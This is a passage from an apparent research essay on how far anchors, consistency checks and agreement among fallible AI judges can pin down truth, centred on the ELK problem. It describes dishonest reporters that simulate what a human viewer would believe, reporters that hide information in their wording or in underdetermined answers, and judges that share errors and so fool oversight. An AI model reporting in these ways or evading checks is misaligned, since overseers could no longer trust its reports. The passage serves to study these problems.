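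We would have to check far more questions if any labelling could be a rival. With 600 questions, we would have to check 571 to exclude every labelling with 30 or more mistakes, because a rival could make all its mistakes on any 30 we left unchecked.

The formula also assumes that the anchors are correct. If 1% of them are wrong at random, the truth has only about a 10% chance of matching all 231. Choosing the candidate that disagrees with the fewest anchors would then work better. The truth would disagree with about two anchors on average, and a rival that is wrong on 5% of items would disagree with about 14. This method works for random mistakes, but if the checkers make the same mistake as a rival, the resulting anchor favours the rival over the truth.

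### Questions that nobody can check

In the formula, ε is the rival's error rate on the items from which we draw the anchors. Suppose people can check half the questions, and a rival's answers match what a careful person would conclude. They are right on all the checkable questions and wrong on 30% of the others, so the overall error rate is 15%. For a thousand rivals with that error rate, the formula gives 77 anchors. But every anchor comes from the checkable half, where this rival's ε is zero, so no number of anchors excludes it.

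One such rival is the reporter that works out what a person watching the video would conclude. *Eliciting latent knowledge* calls it the *human simulator*, and calls the reporter that translates what the system represents the *direct translator*. The main example is the SmartVault, a building in which an AI system operates many devices to protect a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot follow the system's more complicated plans, some of which replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict what the camera will show, the system must somehow take the tampering into account, so it seems to have the information that people need.

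The developers train the reporter on situations in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious, so the translator and the simulator give the same answers. When a more capable AI later hides a theft behind convincing footage, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it is safe. Mistakes in the training labels make the problem worse, because the simulator copies them and so fits the labels better than the translator does.

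This argument shows that training could produce the simulator, not that it will. Canavan and colleagues' easy-to-hard probe sometimes carried over fairly well to hard questions. When that happens, something other than the anchors, such as salience or simplicity, is favouring the truth.

### Anchors from better-informed people

One way to get anchors where an observer would go wrong is to ask someone who knows more. *Eliciting latent knowledge* considers having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that those were exploited, and concludes that the camera is working. The operator's label is correct, so it rules out a reporter that simulates the observer.

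It does not rule out a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks for all hundred vulnerabilities. That reporter would still miss an attack that exploits physics no human understands, such as one that corrupts computer memory under conditions that look harmless.

AI assistants could teach people the missing physics so that people could label such attacks too. But even if the assistants were honest and effective, explaining everything the system has learned might take much more computation than training it did. For example, Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggest that a model that can explain why proteins fold as they do could take far more computation to train than one that only predicts how they fold. With limited computation, people still could not check some of what the system has learned.

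A more speculative proposal is to search directly for the change in people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions of the footage. But the most predictive picture may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, so people who adopted it could predict the footage perfectly and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

All these proposals extend the range of questions that people can check, which is valuable in itself. But for any procedure used to produce the labels, there is a rival that gives the same answers as the procedure. This rival matches every anchor that the procedure gets right, and is wrong only where the procedure would be wrong too.

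### Scoring more than the answers

If anchors cannot separate the two reporters, a training method could try to penalise the simulator for how it works. One idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge* is to reward reporters that rely on early stages of the system's computation. The translator can report a theft as soon as the system has computed that it will occur, but the simulator has to wait for the predicted footage, because a clue near the end might change what a viewer believes.

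This idea fails if the robber is cautious. Suppose the robber first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the robber controls the camera, it is clear that viewers will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet clear whether the robber will take it, so the simulator can produce its answer first.

A different penalty compares answers across situations. Suppose tampering occurs in two situations with nearly identical actions and footage, but a viewer could spot it in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that one looks suspicious. To avoid the penalty, a dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across many situations, which might take more computation than answering honestly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu suspect that some dishonest way of staying consistent always exists, since otherwise "the consistency checks suffice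 to determine the truth all on their own". They do not regard this argument as watertight, and they think some consistency check might let an honest reporter use much less computation than a dishonest one.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which had published the problem, offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 for 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, according to its *ELK prize results*. Each of the main families of proposals had a counterexample.

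The most intuitive proposals start from two situations with the same footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which it is gone. The simulator must answer identically in both, while the translator's answers differ. Rewarding a reporter whose answers vary with the system's internal state would rule out the simulator but would not ensure true answers, because a dishonest reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage.

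Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help another AI system, for example to work out the first system's internal state. A dishonest reporter could hide the useful information in its choice of words. Even if the method removes differences in wording and requires the answers to be consistent, the reporter can still hide information in its answers about things the footage leaves open. Alignment Research Center gives the example of what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Each question that can consistently be answered either way lets the reporter encode one bit.

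Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that answers should change gradually. Suppose a robber steals a diamond after raising a screen that shows the camera a fake picture of the room. In a series of attempts, the screen goes up in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until it rises between two frames and leaves no trace. The translator reports a theft every time. The simulator reports a theft in the first nine attempts and then, after a tiny change in speed, reports that the diamond is safe. The proposal works if small changes in the world correspond to small changes in the system's internal state. But a system might represent the world as a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" changes the list only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes.

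These counterexamples are deliberately pessimistic. The research method was to reject a proposal as soon as anyone could describe one plausible system on which it would fail, so the results do not show how often the proposals would fail on real systems. Some of the prize-winning proposals fail only under further unfavourable assumptions and might help in practice.

### Answers linked by known relations

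Consistency constraints can also work together with anchors by carrying information from checked answers to unchecked ones. Song (2026), in *Relational Response Fields*, describes mathematically when this works for numerical answers. Suppose we ask a model for the height of the lighthouse in metres and again in centimetres. Even without knowing the correct height, we know the second answer should be 100 times the first. Song calls the collection of answers, together with their known relations, a relational response field.

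Let z be the list of answers. A relation between answers i and j has a mismatch

zⱼ − T(zᵢ),

where T is the known rule, here multiplication by 100. The operator D turns the list of answers into a list of all the mismatches, so Dz contains only zeros when every relation holds. If the lighthouse is 30 metres tall, the correct answers are 30 and 3,000. But 40 and 4,000 also fit together perfectly. The difference between the two lists is h = (10, 1,000), and Dh = 0. The relations cannot detect a change in this direction.

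Song proves that a method that receives only the mismatches cannot separate two lists that differ by an h for which Dh = 0. Since D(z + h) = Dz + Dh = Dz, the method has the same input in both cases, and its average error must be at least half the size of h in at least one of them. This is the numerical counterpart of the ties between labellings. Rephrasing the question does not remove the ambiguity if the model makes the same mistake every time.

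An anchor adds a measurement from outside, such as a surveyor's figure for the height. Let A be the operator that picks out whatever the anchors measure. If at most k of the model's answers are wrong, the *margin* is

γₖ = the smallest value of √(‖Dh‖² + ‖Ah‖²) / ‖h‖,

where h ranges over all nonzero changes to at most 2k answers, and ‖h‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in h. The margin finds the change that the relations and anchors detect least, and measures how strongly they respond to it. The limit is 2k because two explanations that each blame k answers can differ in up to 2k places.

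We can recover the correct answers from any errors in at most k places exactly when the margin is positive. If the margin is zero, at least two explanations fit the evidence equally well. When the measurements are slightly noisy, the size of the margin also matters. With noise of at most 0.02 and a margin of 0.5, an estimate that fits the measurements and treats at most k answers as wrong is off by at most 2 × 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.08. Song also proves that no method can do much better than this bound in the worst case.

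Suppose we ask for the height in metres in two wordings, and at most one answer is wrong. If the answers are 30 and 35, we cannot tell which to correct, and γ₁ is zero. If a surveyor has measured the height, we can anchor one answer, and γ₁ rises to about 0.62.

With four wordings, we might not need the surveyor. If the answers are 30, 30, 35 and 30, and we know that at most one is wrong, the third must be wrong. Consistency recovers the truth here without an anchor, but only because we assume mistakes are rare. If the model wrongly answers 35 all four times, there is no mismatch to correct. Such a shared mistake falls outside the theory's assumptions, and it may be the most worrying case for a safety researcher.

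### Where an anchor helps and why copies do not

The position of an anchor can matter more than the number of anchors. Suppose ten questions are all related to each other, two more are related only to each other, and at most one answer is wrong. The relations among the ten are already enough to expose a single error in that group. However many of those ten answers we anchor, the margin stays at zero until we anchor one of the two answers in the isolated pair.

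Repeating a relation adds no information either. If we list the same relation sixteen times, ‖Dh‖² grows and the margin appears to improve. Song therefore divides a fixed weight among the copies, which leaves the margin unchanged. Asking the model the same question several times can average out random errors, but it doesn't reveal the directions that the relations miss.

Song tested these predictions on artificial data with known correct answers:

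- An error shared across all the answers produced a mismatch of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero up to rounding, while the answers had an error of 0.877.
- With six separate pairs, the margin stayed at zero until every pair had an anchor. It then jumped to 0.524, and exact recovery became possible.
- Repeating each relation up to 16 times left the margin at 0.309.

These results confirm that the calculations behave as the theorems require.

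Another experiment used real mistakes by language models on arithmetic problems and small programming tasks. For each task, Song combined three correct answers with one wrong answer from the same model, and tried ten arrangements of relations and anchors. For the two smallest models, every arrangement with a positive margin recovered the correct answers in every case. Arrangements with a zero margin did so in 22% to 89% of cases.

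The most instructive comparison moved an anchor while keeping the numbers of relations and anchors the same. Three of the four answers were related to each other, and the fourth had no relation to them. Anchoring one of the three related answers gave exact recovery in 69% to 89% of cases. Moving that anchor to the fourth answer raised this to 100%.

The perfect scores follow largely from the design of the experiment. Each case had exactly one wrong answer and no noise, the conditions under which the theorem guarantees recovery. Every positive margin gave a perfect score, so these cases also could not show whether a larger positive margin makes recovery easier.

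The models' unaltered answers were harder to repair. On 128 arithmetic problems, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters was right 19.5% of the time. Taking a majority vote over four related versions of each problem gave 18.0%. Using exact arithmetic to choose among the four answers raised accuracy only to 22.7%, because none of the answers to the other problems was correct. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 87.5% initially, 89.1% by majority vote and 92.2% with exact arithmetic. Self-checking did not replace an anchor, and when Microsoft's Phi-3-mini reviewed its own answers to the arithmetic problems, its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 10.9%.

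The theory has limits even when its relations are correct. A wrong anchor can produce a large margin, and the method will then recover the wrong answer with high confidence. The margin also depends on what the measurements can detect. Song represents each program by its outputs on eight public tests, so a program that passes all eight but fails a hidden test looks identical to a correct one. Adding more relations between the same eight outputs would not reveal the fault, just as asking more easy questions would not expose the human simulator.

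The main theorems also require linear relations, such as equality or multiplication by a constant. The rule for "and" is not linear, because the label of a conjunction is the product of the labels of its parts. For such relations, Song proves only that no other solution lies close to the correct one, so a different labelling further away could satisfy the same relations and anchors.

### From checked atoms to complex statements

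Logical rules allow a stronger guarantee when they determine the labels of complex statements from those of simpler ones. If two labellings agree on every atom and both follow the rules for "not" and "and", they agree on every statement. Otherwise, there would be a shortest statement on which they disagree. It could not be an atom, so a rule would determine its label from the labels of shorter statements. The labellings agree on those, so the rule would give both the same label, a contradiction.

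This is why labelling k atoms is enough, however long the compound statements become. The argument also covers statements about infinitely many cases, such as "Some number has property P", which is true exactly when at least one of the statements "0 has P", "1 has P" and so on is true. A label may depend on infinitely many statements, but each path down through simpler statements reaches an atom after finitely many steps.

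To use this result on a hard question, we need rules that derive the answer from statements we can check. For example, we can determine whether "the bridge is closed and the ferry is running" is true by checking each part. But no such rules derive "the diamond is in the vault" from what the camera shows, so correct labels for the footage don't rule out the human simulator.

The proof also depends on every path ending. In an endless list of statements where each is the negation of the next, the labels can alternate starting with either true or false. Both labellings obey the rule everywhere, and the list never reaches an atom whose label would settle which is correct.

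### Different truths about the same numbers

*Satisfaction is not absolute* (Hamkins and Yang, 2013) describes a much less artificial failure of the same kind. The usual axioms of arithmetic hold for 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they also hold in *nonstandard models*, which contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. Logicians can code sentences as numbers, so a nonstandard model also contains codes for "sentences" of nonstandard length. One of these consists of H copies of "not" followed by "0 = 1", where H is one of the extra numbers. Removing one "not" at a time leaves H − 1 copies, then H − 2, and no ordinary number of steps reaches "0 = 1".

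A *truth predicate* for such a model is a labelling of all its sentences, including the nonstandard ones, that satisfies four conditions introduced by the logician Alfred Tarski:

- An atomic sentence, such as "2 + 2 = 4", is true exactly when the model's arithmetic makes it true.
- "Not p" is true exactly when p is not.
- "p and q" is true exactly when both p and q are.
- "There is a number with property P" is true exactly when "n has P" is true for some number n in the model.

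Some models have several incompatible truth predicates, even though each predicate labels all the atoms correctly and obeys every rule. Stanisław Krajewski proved this in the 1970s, and Hamkins and Yang give a short version of the proof. They start with any model that has a truth predicate and consider the larger models that extend it without changing which ordinary statements hold. If none of these had more than one truth predicate, the four conditions would completely determine the predicate, and by a theorem of Evert Beth, anything determined in this way has an explicit definition. A formula of arithmetic would then define truth in arithmetic. But Tarski had proved that no such formula exists, because for any candidate formula we can construct a sentence that is true exactly when the formula does not apply to it.

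Adding a principle of induction does not restore uniqueness. Induction would settle the sentence with H copies of "not", which must be true if H is odd and false if H is even. But two truth predicates can each satisfy induction and still be incompatible. Induction would prove that they agree if it also held for statements that involve both predicates, but for incompatible predicates it does not.

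Hamkins and Yang also show that two models of set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, can have the same natural numbers, addition and multiplication, yet differ on whether some sentence of arithmetic is true. Their direct proof uses a symmetry. In a suitable nonstandard model, there are two sentences, σ and τ, whose codes share every property that a formula of arithmetic can express, although σ is true in the model and τ is false. Some rearrangement of the model's natural numbers then preserves all of arithmetic while moving τ to the place of σ. Applying it to the whole model produces a second model with the same arithmetic, in which σ is false. As with the ring of equally spaced hues, the rearrangement preserves every relation, but here it changes which sentences are true.

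Hamkins and Yang argue from this that someone who believes the natural numbers form a definite structure needs a further reason to believe that every statement about them is definitely true or false.

The disagreements never affect a sentence of finite length, because the proof from the shortest disagreement works for those sentences. Everything a language model reads or writes has finite length, so endless sentences are not a practical danger. Circular support is a more realistic way for a chain to have no end. Suppose our only evidence that the harbour log is accurate is the harbourmaster's word, and our only evidence that the harbourmaster is honest is the log. If we assume that the log is accurate exactly when the harbourmaster is honest, we can consistently label both claims true or both false. An independent check of either claim would settle the other.

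## Independent judges: what agreement reveals without labels

Anchors require someone who can establish the right answer. When nobody can, we may still be able to infer how accurate each of several fallible judges is from how often they agree. This works if their errors are *independent given the truth*, meaning that among the true claims, and separately among the false ones, a mistake by one judge makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely.

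### Three judges and three agreement rates

Suppose three residents label the same long list of claims about the harbour. The first is right with probability p and the second with probability q, and each is as accurate on true claims as on false ones. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

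2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The left side is the agreement correlation, which is 1 for judges who always agree and 0 for judges who agree half the time. The right side has one factor for each judge, which we call the judge's edge. The edge is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong.

Let the three accuracies be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. We see only the agreement rates.

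| Judges | Agreement rate | Agreement correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| First and third | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Second and third | 0.62 | 0.24 |

To find the first judge's edge, multiply the two correlations that involve this judge and divide by the remaining one. The other judges' edges cancel, which leaves

(2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

The edge is therefore 0.8 or −0.8, so the first judge's accuracy is 0.9 or 0.1. If it is 0.9, the other two judges' accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7. If it is 0.1, they are 0.2 and 0.3.

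The global flip arises here too, because judges who are nearly always wrong agree with each other as often as judges who are nearly always right. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell) rules out the flip by assuming that every judge beats chance. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) assumes only that most judges do. Either assumption is reasonable for ordinary questions, but it could fail on questions subject to a popular misconception, where most people may do worse than chance.

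Two judges would not be enough. A correlation of 0.48 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, but also 0.98 and 0.75. The list of claims also has to be long. With only 100, chance could easily move the lowest correlation from 0.24 to 0.14, and the formula would then give the first judge an impossible edge of 1.05.

### Judges who lean one way

Many judges err more often on one kind of item than on another. A cautious doctor may miss few cases of a disease but wrongly diagnose many healthy people. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate such error rates when a patient's true condition is unknown. In one of its examples, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

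Their method starts with a guess about each patient's condition, such as the majority opinion. It uses the guess to estimate every observer's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Parisi and colleagues point out that the result can depend on the starting guess.

In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, Walter and Irwig (1988) explain by counting why three observers are again the minimum. Each observer has one error rate for people with the condition and another for people without it, and the share of people with the condition is also unknown, so three observers give seven unknowns. Their yes/no answers can form eight patterns whose frequencies add up to 1, which gives seven independent numbers. Two observers give five unknowns but only three independent numbers.

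Equal counts do not guarantee a unique solution. To establish uniqueness, *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) uses a theorem by Kruskal about tables that classify people in three ways. *Estimating multivariate latent-structure models* (2016) notes that such results still leave the labels of the hidden categories undetermined, and calls this ambiguity "inherently unresolvable". With two categories, swapping the labels is the global flip.

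Walter and Irwig applied the method to three radiologists who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. All three saw thickening of the lung lining in 34 men, and none saw it in 1,513. From the counts for the eight possible combinations of readings, they estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition. They also estimated that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of cases, and wrongly reported the condition in 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0% of the other men.

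The second radiologist looks the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig add that the data also fit correlated errors between the first and third. Seven numbers are just enough to estimate seven unknowns, so none are left to test the independence assumption. A fourth radiologist would have left six numbers for that test.

### Agreement about something other than truth

The formula can also measure accuracy about the wrong thing. Suppose our three residents know only what most people in town believe, and that belief is right about 70% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones. The residents recall it correctly with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and their memory lapses are independent. Their agreement rates are the same as before, so the formula again returns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but their accuracies about the claims themselves are 0.66, 0.62 and 0.58. All three still beat chance, so the assumption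 that removed the global flip does not rule out this error.

Parisi and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which a *cartel* of judges aims at some labelling other than the truth. If a few cartel members sit among honest judges, the correlations can no longer be explained by one edge per judge, which can expose the second target. Their vote-weighting method can resist a small enough cartel. But their formulas imply that if every judge belongs to the cartel, the correlations again fit a single target.

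### Judges who share mistakes

Three copies of one model agree on every claim. All three correlations are 1, so the formula gives each copy an accuracy of 1 (or 0), even if the model is right only 60% of the time.

If the judges' errors are partly dependent, the formula can rank the judges in the wrong order. Suppose that the agreement rates of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62 come from 100 claims and that the third judge is right about all of them. The first judge agrees with the third on 66 claims and the second agrees with the third on 62, so those are the numbers they get right. The formula still returns accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which puts the perfect judge last. It overestimates the first two judges because they are both wrong on 23 claims, whereas independent errors would coincide on about 13.

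Platanios and colleagues write the agreement rate without assuming independence as

a = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the judges' error rates and e₁₂ is the rate at which they err together. With N judges, there are always N more unknown rates than equations. Platanios and colleagues therefore choose the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as the agreement rates allow.

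They tried this on four programs that sorted noun phrases into categories such as "river" or "bird", each using different evidence, such as spelling or nearby verbs. With three of the programs and strict independence, the estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some were impossible. With all four and the relaxed assumption, they were off by only 0.5 points. But the relaxed method would still give each of three copies of a model an error rate of zero, because that fits their agreement and involves no dependence.

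### How similar language models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even after accounting for shared developers. Some of it may come from especially plausible wrong answers. The three-judge formula still fails in that case, because a question that leads every judge to the same mistake also breaks the independence assumption.

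For a panel of k judges, we can summarise the dependence by the average correlation ρ between their errors. By a standard formula, the panel then carries about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time.

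Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Combining the votes with Dawid and Skene's method or accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) shows that when judges tend to fail in the same way, methods that assume independence can remain worse than methods that model the dependence, however many judges we add.

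Newer models are more accurate but share more of their remaining mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. On one dataset, the models were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On a safety dataset, their accuracy averaged 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

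If every pair of judges in the safety results matched these averages, two judges would err together on 0.29² + 0.60 × 0.29 × 0.71 ≈ 0.208 of the items and agree on 1 − 0.58 + 0.415 ≈ 0.835. The three-judge formula would then estimate each judge's accuracy at about 91%, which is 20 points too high.

More varied judges do make more independent mistakes. In the same study, the average error correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies, so the independence gained by adding weak judges can come with lower accuracy. Using a different type of judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found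 correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested whether probes' errors are less correlated than those of models' answers, since two models could give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. In 15 open-weight models, the errors of probes trained on labelled claims were at least as correlated as those of the answers. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims when judged by their answers and 9.1% when judged by their probes, but this improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy.

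Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Even so, the share of false claims that both probes accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two judges with the same error rate e both accept a false claim with probability

e² + ρe(1 − e),

so reducing ρ affects only the last term, which made up about half of the total here.

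### What follows without independence

If judges' errors can depend on each other in any way, their votes give no information about what share of the claims is true. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. Any pattern of votes could have come from judges who answer without regard to the truth, in which case the share of true claims could be anything from 0% to 100%. Assuming that judges are at least as likely to say "true" about true claims as about false ones does not help, because they could still be equally likely to say it about both.

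Outside information about the judges helps. Suppose we know from checked examples that a panel accepts at least 90% of true claims and rejects at least 90% of false ones. If it accepts 60% of a new list, the share of true claims must lie between (0.6 + 0.9 − 1)/0.9 ≈ 56% and 0.6/0.9 ≈ 67%. We cannot get those error rates from the panel's votes alone. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) similarly finds that three judges' votes do not determine how dependent the judges are, so any limit on the dependence must come from other information.

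We can learn from disagreement, by contrast, without assuming anything about the judges. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) works out which scores are logically possible given the judges' answers. Two judges who disagree even once cannot both have perfect scores, but if they agree on every question, they could share any score from all right to all wrong.

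In our example, the second and third judges disagree on 38 of the 100 claims. Exactly one is wrong each time, so they make at least 38 mistakes between them, and at least one makes 19 or more. The three judges therefore cannot all be more than 81% accurate. This bound is much weaker than the estimates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but it remains correct when the third judge is perfect and the other two share mistakes.

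Even a judge's totals can rule out some possibilities. Suppose one judge sorts ten items into two categories, putting four in the first and six in the second. Before we see these totals, there are 286 possible combinations of how many items actually belong in the first category and how many the judge gets right in each category. The totals leave 35, since zero to four of the judge's first-category answers could be right, and zero to six of the second-category answers. These 35 include a perfect score and a score of zero.

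Corrada-Emmanuel uses this logic to build an alarm for AI judges. In one example, GPT-4 and a group of human graders compared 25 pairs of responses. GPT-4 called three pairs ties and preferred the second response in 18, while the human graders called ten pairs ties and preferred the second response in ten. Whatever the correct answers are, at least one of the two graders must be right on no more than about 46% of the items in at least one category. A user who required 50% in every category would know that at least one grader had failed, though not which one.

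Gorbett and colleagues combine two judges with the negation constraint. They pair each claim with an opposite so that exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both judges accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses the shared error when both accept only the false claim, because this looks the same as both accepting only the true one. On three datasets, the typical share of false claims among those that two models both accepted ranged from 8% to 37%, but the check could guarantee only a minimum of 2% to 11%. Judges trained to avoid contradictions would trigger the check less often, even if they shared as many mistakes.

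### When judges can rank without being accurate

Sometimes we only need to know which of several AI systems gives better answers. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that a single judge can be enough for this, without labels, when the only scores are pass and fail. The judge must beat chance and have the same error rates for every system.

Suppose the judge passes 70% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. If a share π of a system's answers are good, its pass rate is

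0.4 + (0.7 − 0.4)π.

The pass rate rises with π, the share of good answers, so the ranking is correct. A system with 60% good answers gets a pass rate of 58%, and one with 50% gets 55%. If the judge passed bad answers more often than good ones, the ranking would be reversed. When a judge may favour its own answers but treats all other systems alike, two judges and at least four systems are enough.

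With three or more score levels, the same assumptions no longer guarantee a ranking. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers from each of two systems. The table compares two explanations of the scores, one in which the judge is always right and one in which it gives a 1 to a quarter of the answers that deserve a 2.

| | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores (number of 1s, 2s, 3s) | 20, 60, 20 | 33, 27, 40 | |
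| Average if the judge is always right | 2.00 | 2.07 | B |
| True scores if the judge is harsh on 2s | 0, 80, 20 | 24, 36, 40 | |
| Average if the judge is harsh on 2s | 2.20 | 2.16 | A |

Both explanations fit the judge's scores exactly, and in both the judge treats the two systems alike. More answers with the same proportions would not settle which system is better.

Even for pass and fail, the assumption of equal error rates is hard to meet. If the weaker system's bad answers are more persuasive, so that the judge passes 50% of them instead of 40%, that system's pass rate rises to 60% and it overtakes the better one. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which three AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest records of agents' work, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent could therefore lose its place in the ranking just because it worked more slowly.

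### Paying for reports that nobody can check

*Peer prediction* has a similar ambiguity. It pays people for reports that nobody can verify, based on how those reports compare with other people's. Suppose two residents each judge many claims, half of which are true, and their independent observations are right 90% of the time. If we pay each resident £1 whenever their answers match, they each earn an average of 82p per claim if both report honestly, but £1 if both always answer "true".

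To prevent this, we can subtract £1 whenever one resident's answer matches the other's answer to a different, randomly chosen claim. Honest residents now earn 82p − 50p = 32p, and residents who always say "true" earn nothing. But if both residents report the opposite of what they observe, they also earn 32p, because reversing both answers doesn't change whether they match.

In *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove a general version of this result for a large class of payment schemes whose designer does not know in advance how likely people are to make each observation. Under these schemes, honesty cannot earn more on average than certain arrangements in which everyone relabels their observations in a coordinated way and reports the new labels. Kong and Schoenebeck also construct a scheme under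 which honesty earns as much as any such relabelling, and more than every other stable arrangement in which everyone uses the same strategy.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that, in a symmetric setting with two possible observations, an adjusted scheme can make the honest equilibrium pay more than any other. The difference is probably that the original form of peer prediction relies on knowing in advance how common each observation is. If we already know that most of the claims are true, we have reason to suspect residents who mostly answer "false".

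Language models raise a more serious problem because they can report things other than the truth, such as what most people believe. Suppose two models each predict common belief with 95% accuracy and the truth with 90%, their errors are independent, and each answer is equally common. Under the scheme above, they would each earn about 40p per claim for reporting common belief and 32p for reporting their best guess at the truth. The scheme pays most for whatever the models can match each other on most reliably, so it rewards honesty only if they match most reliably when reporting the truth.

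### Agreement among witnesses

Erik Olsson, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann are among the philosophers who have used probability theory to study when agreement among witnesses supports what they say. The two central conditions are that the witnesses report independently and that each has some credibility alone.

Suppose a boat is missing in one of ten coves, all equally likely. A slightly credible witness names the right cove 20% of the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. The table gives the probability that the witnesses are right when they all name the same cove.

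| Witnesses who name the same cove | Independent, each right 20% of the time | Independent, each only guessing | Right 20% of the time, but all repeat the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 56% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 86% | 10% | 20% |

If five witnesses make mistakes independently, their agreement can be strong evidence even when each is usually wrong, because they would rarely all choose the same wrong cove. Agreement among witnesses who merely guess is no evidence, however many there are, and witnesses who repeat the first one add nothing to that witness's report. The five reports are the same in each case, so we need other evidence about the witnesses to tell which column applies. Language models tend to choose the same wrong answer, so they fall somewhere between the first column and the last.

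## How the system uses a belief

The constraints so far concern how labels fit together, how easily a model predicts them, how short their description is, and whether they match a check or another judge. A different proposal is that, of all the consistent labellings a model's activations encode, the model's beliefs are the ones that guide its actions.

### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein treat a representation as belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements. Each removes some rivals and leaves others.

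| Requirement | What it demands | Rivals it removes | A rival it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly correct labels on settled facts that the model should know | The global flip, and stories that contradict those facts | "True and easy to verify online" |
| Coherence | Labels that obey logic or probability and survive rewording | Features of the wording, such as the presence of "not" | "True in some other world" |
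| Uniformity | One way of reading the labels that works across subjects | Features that match the truth on only one subject | What a well-read person would say |
| Use | Labels that the model relies on when it chooses its output | Labellings that the model encodes but does not act on | Alice's beliefs, if the task is to predict Alice |

Accuracy is required because beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model succeeds, and true beliefs do that best. The requirement applies only to facts we expect the model to get right. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where we would start with whether it is raining and leave monetary policy for later. But many other properties coincide with truth on such easy facts, so accuracy alone cannot identify a belief. Coherence alone is also too weak, because every possible world satisfies it.

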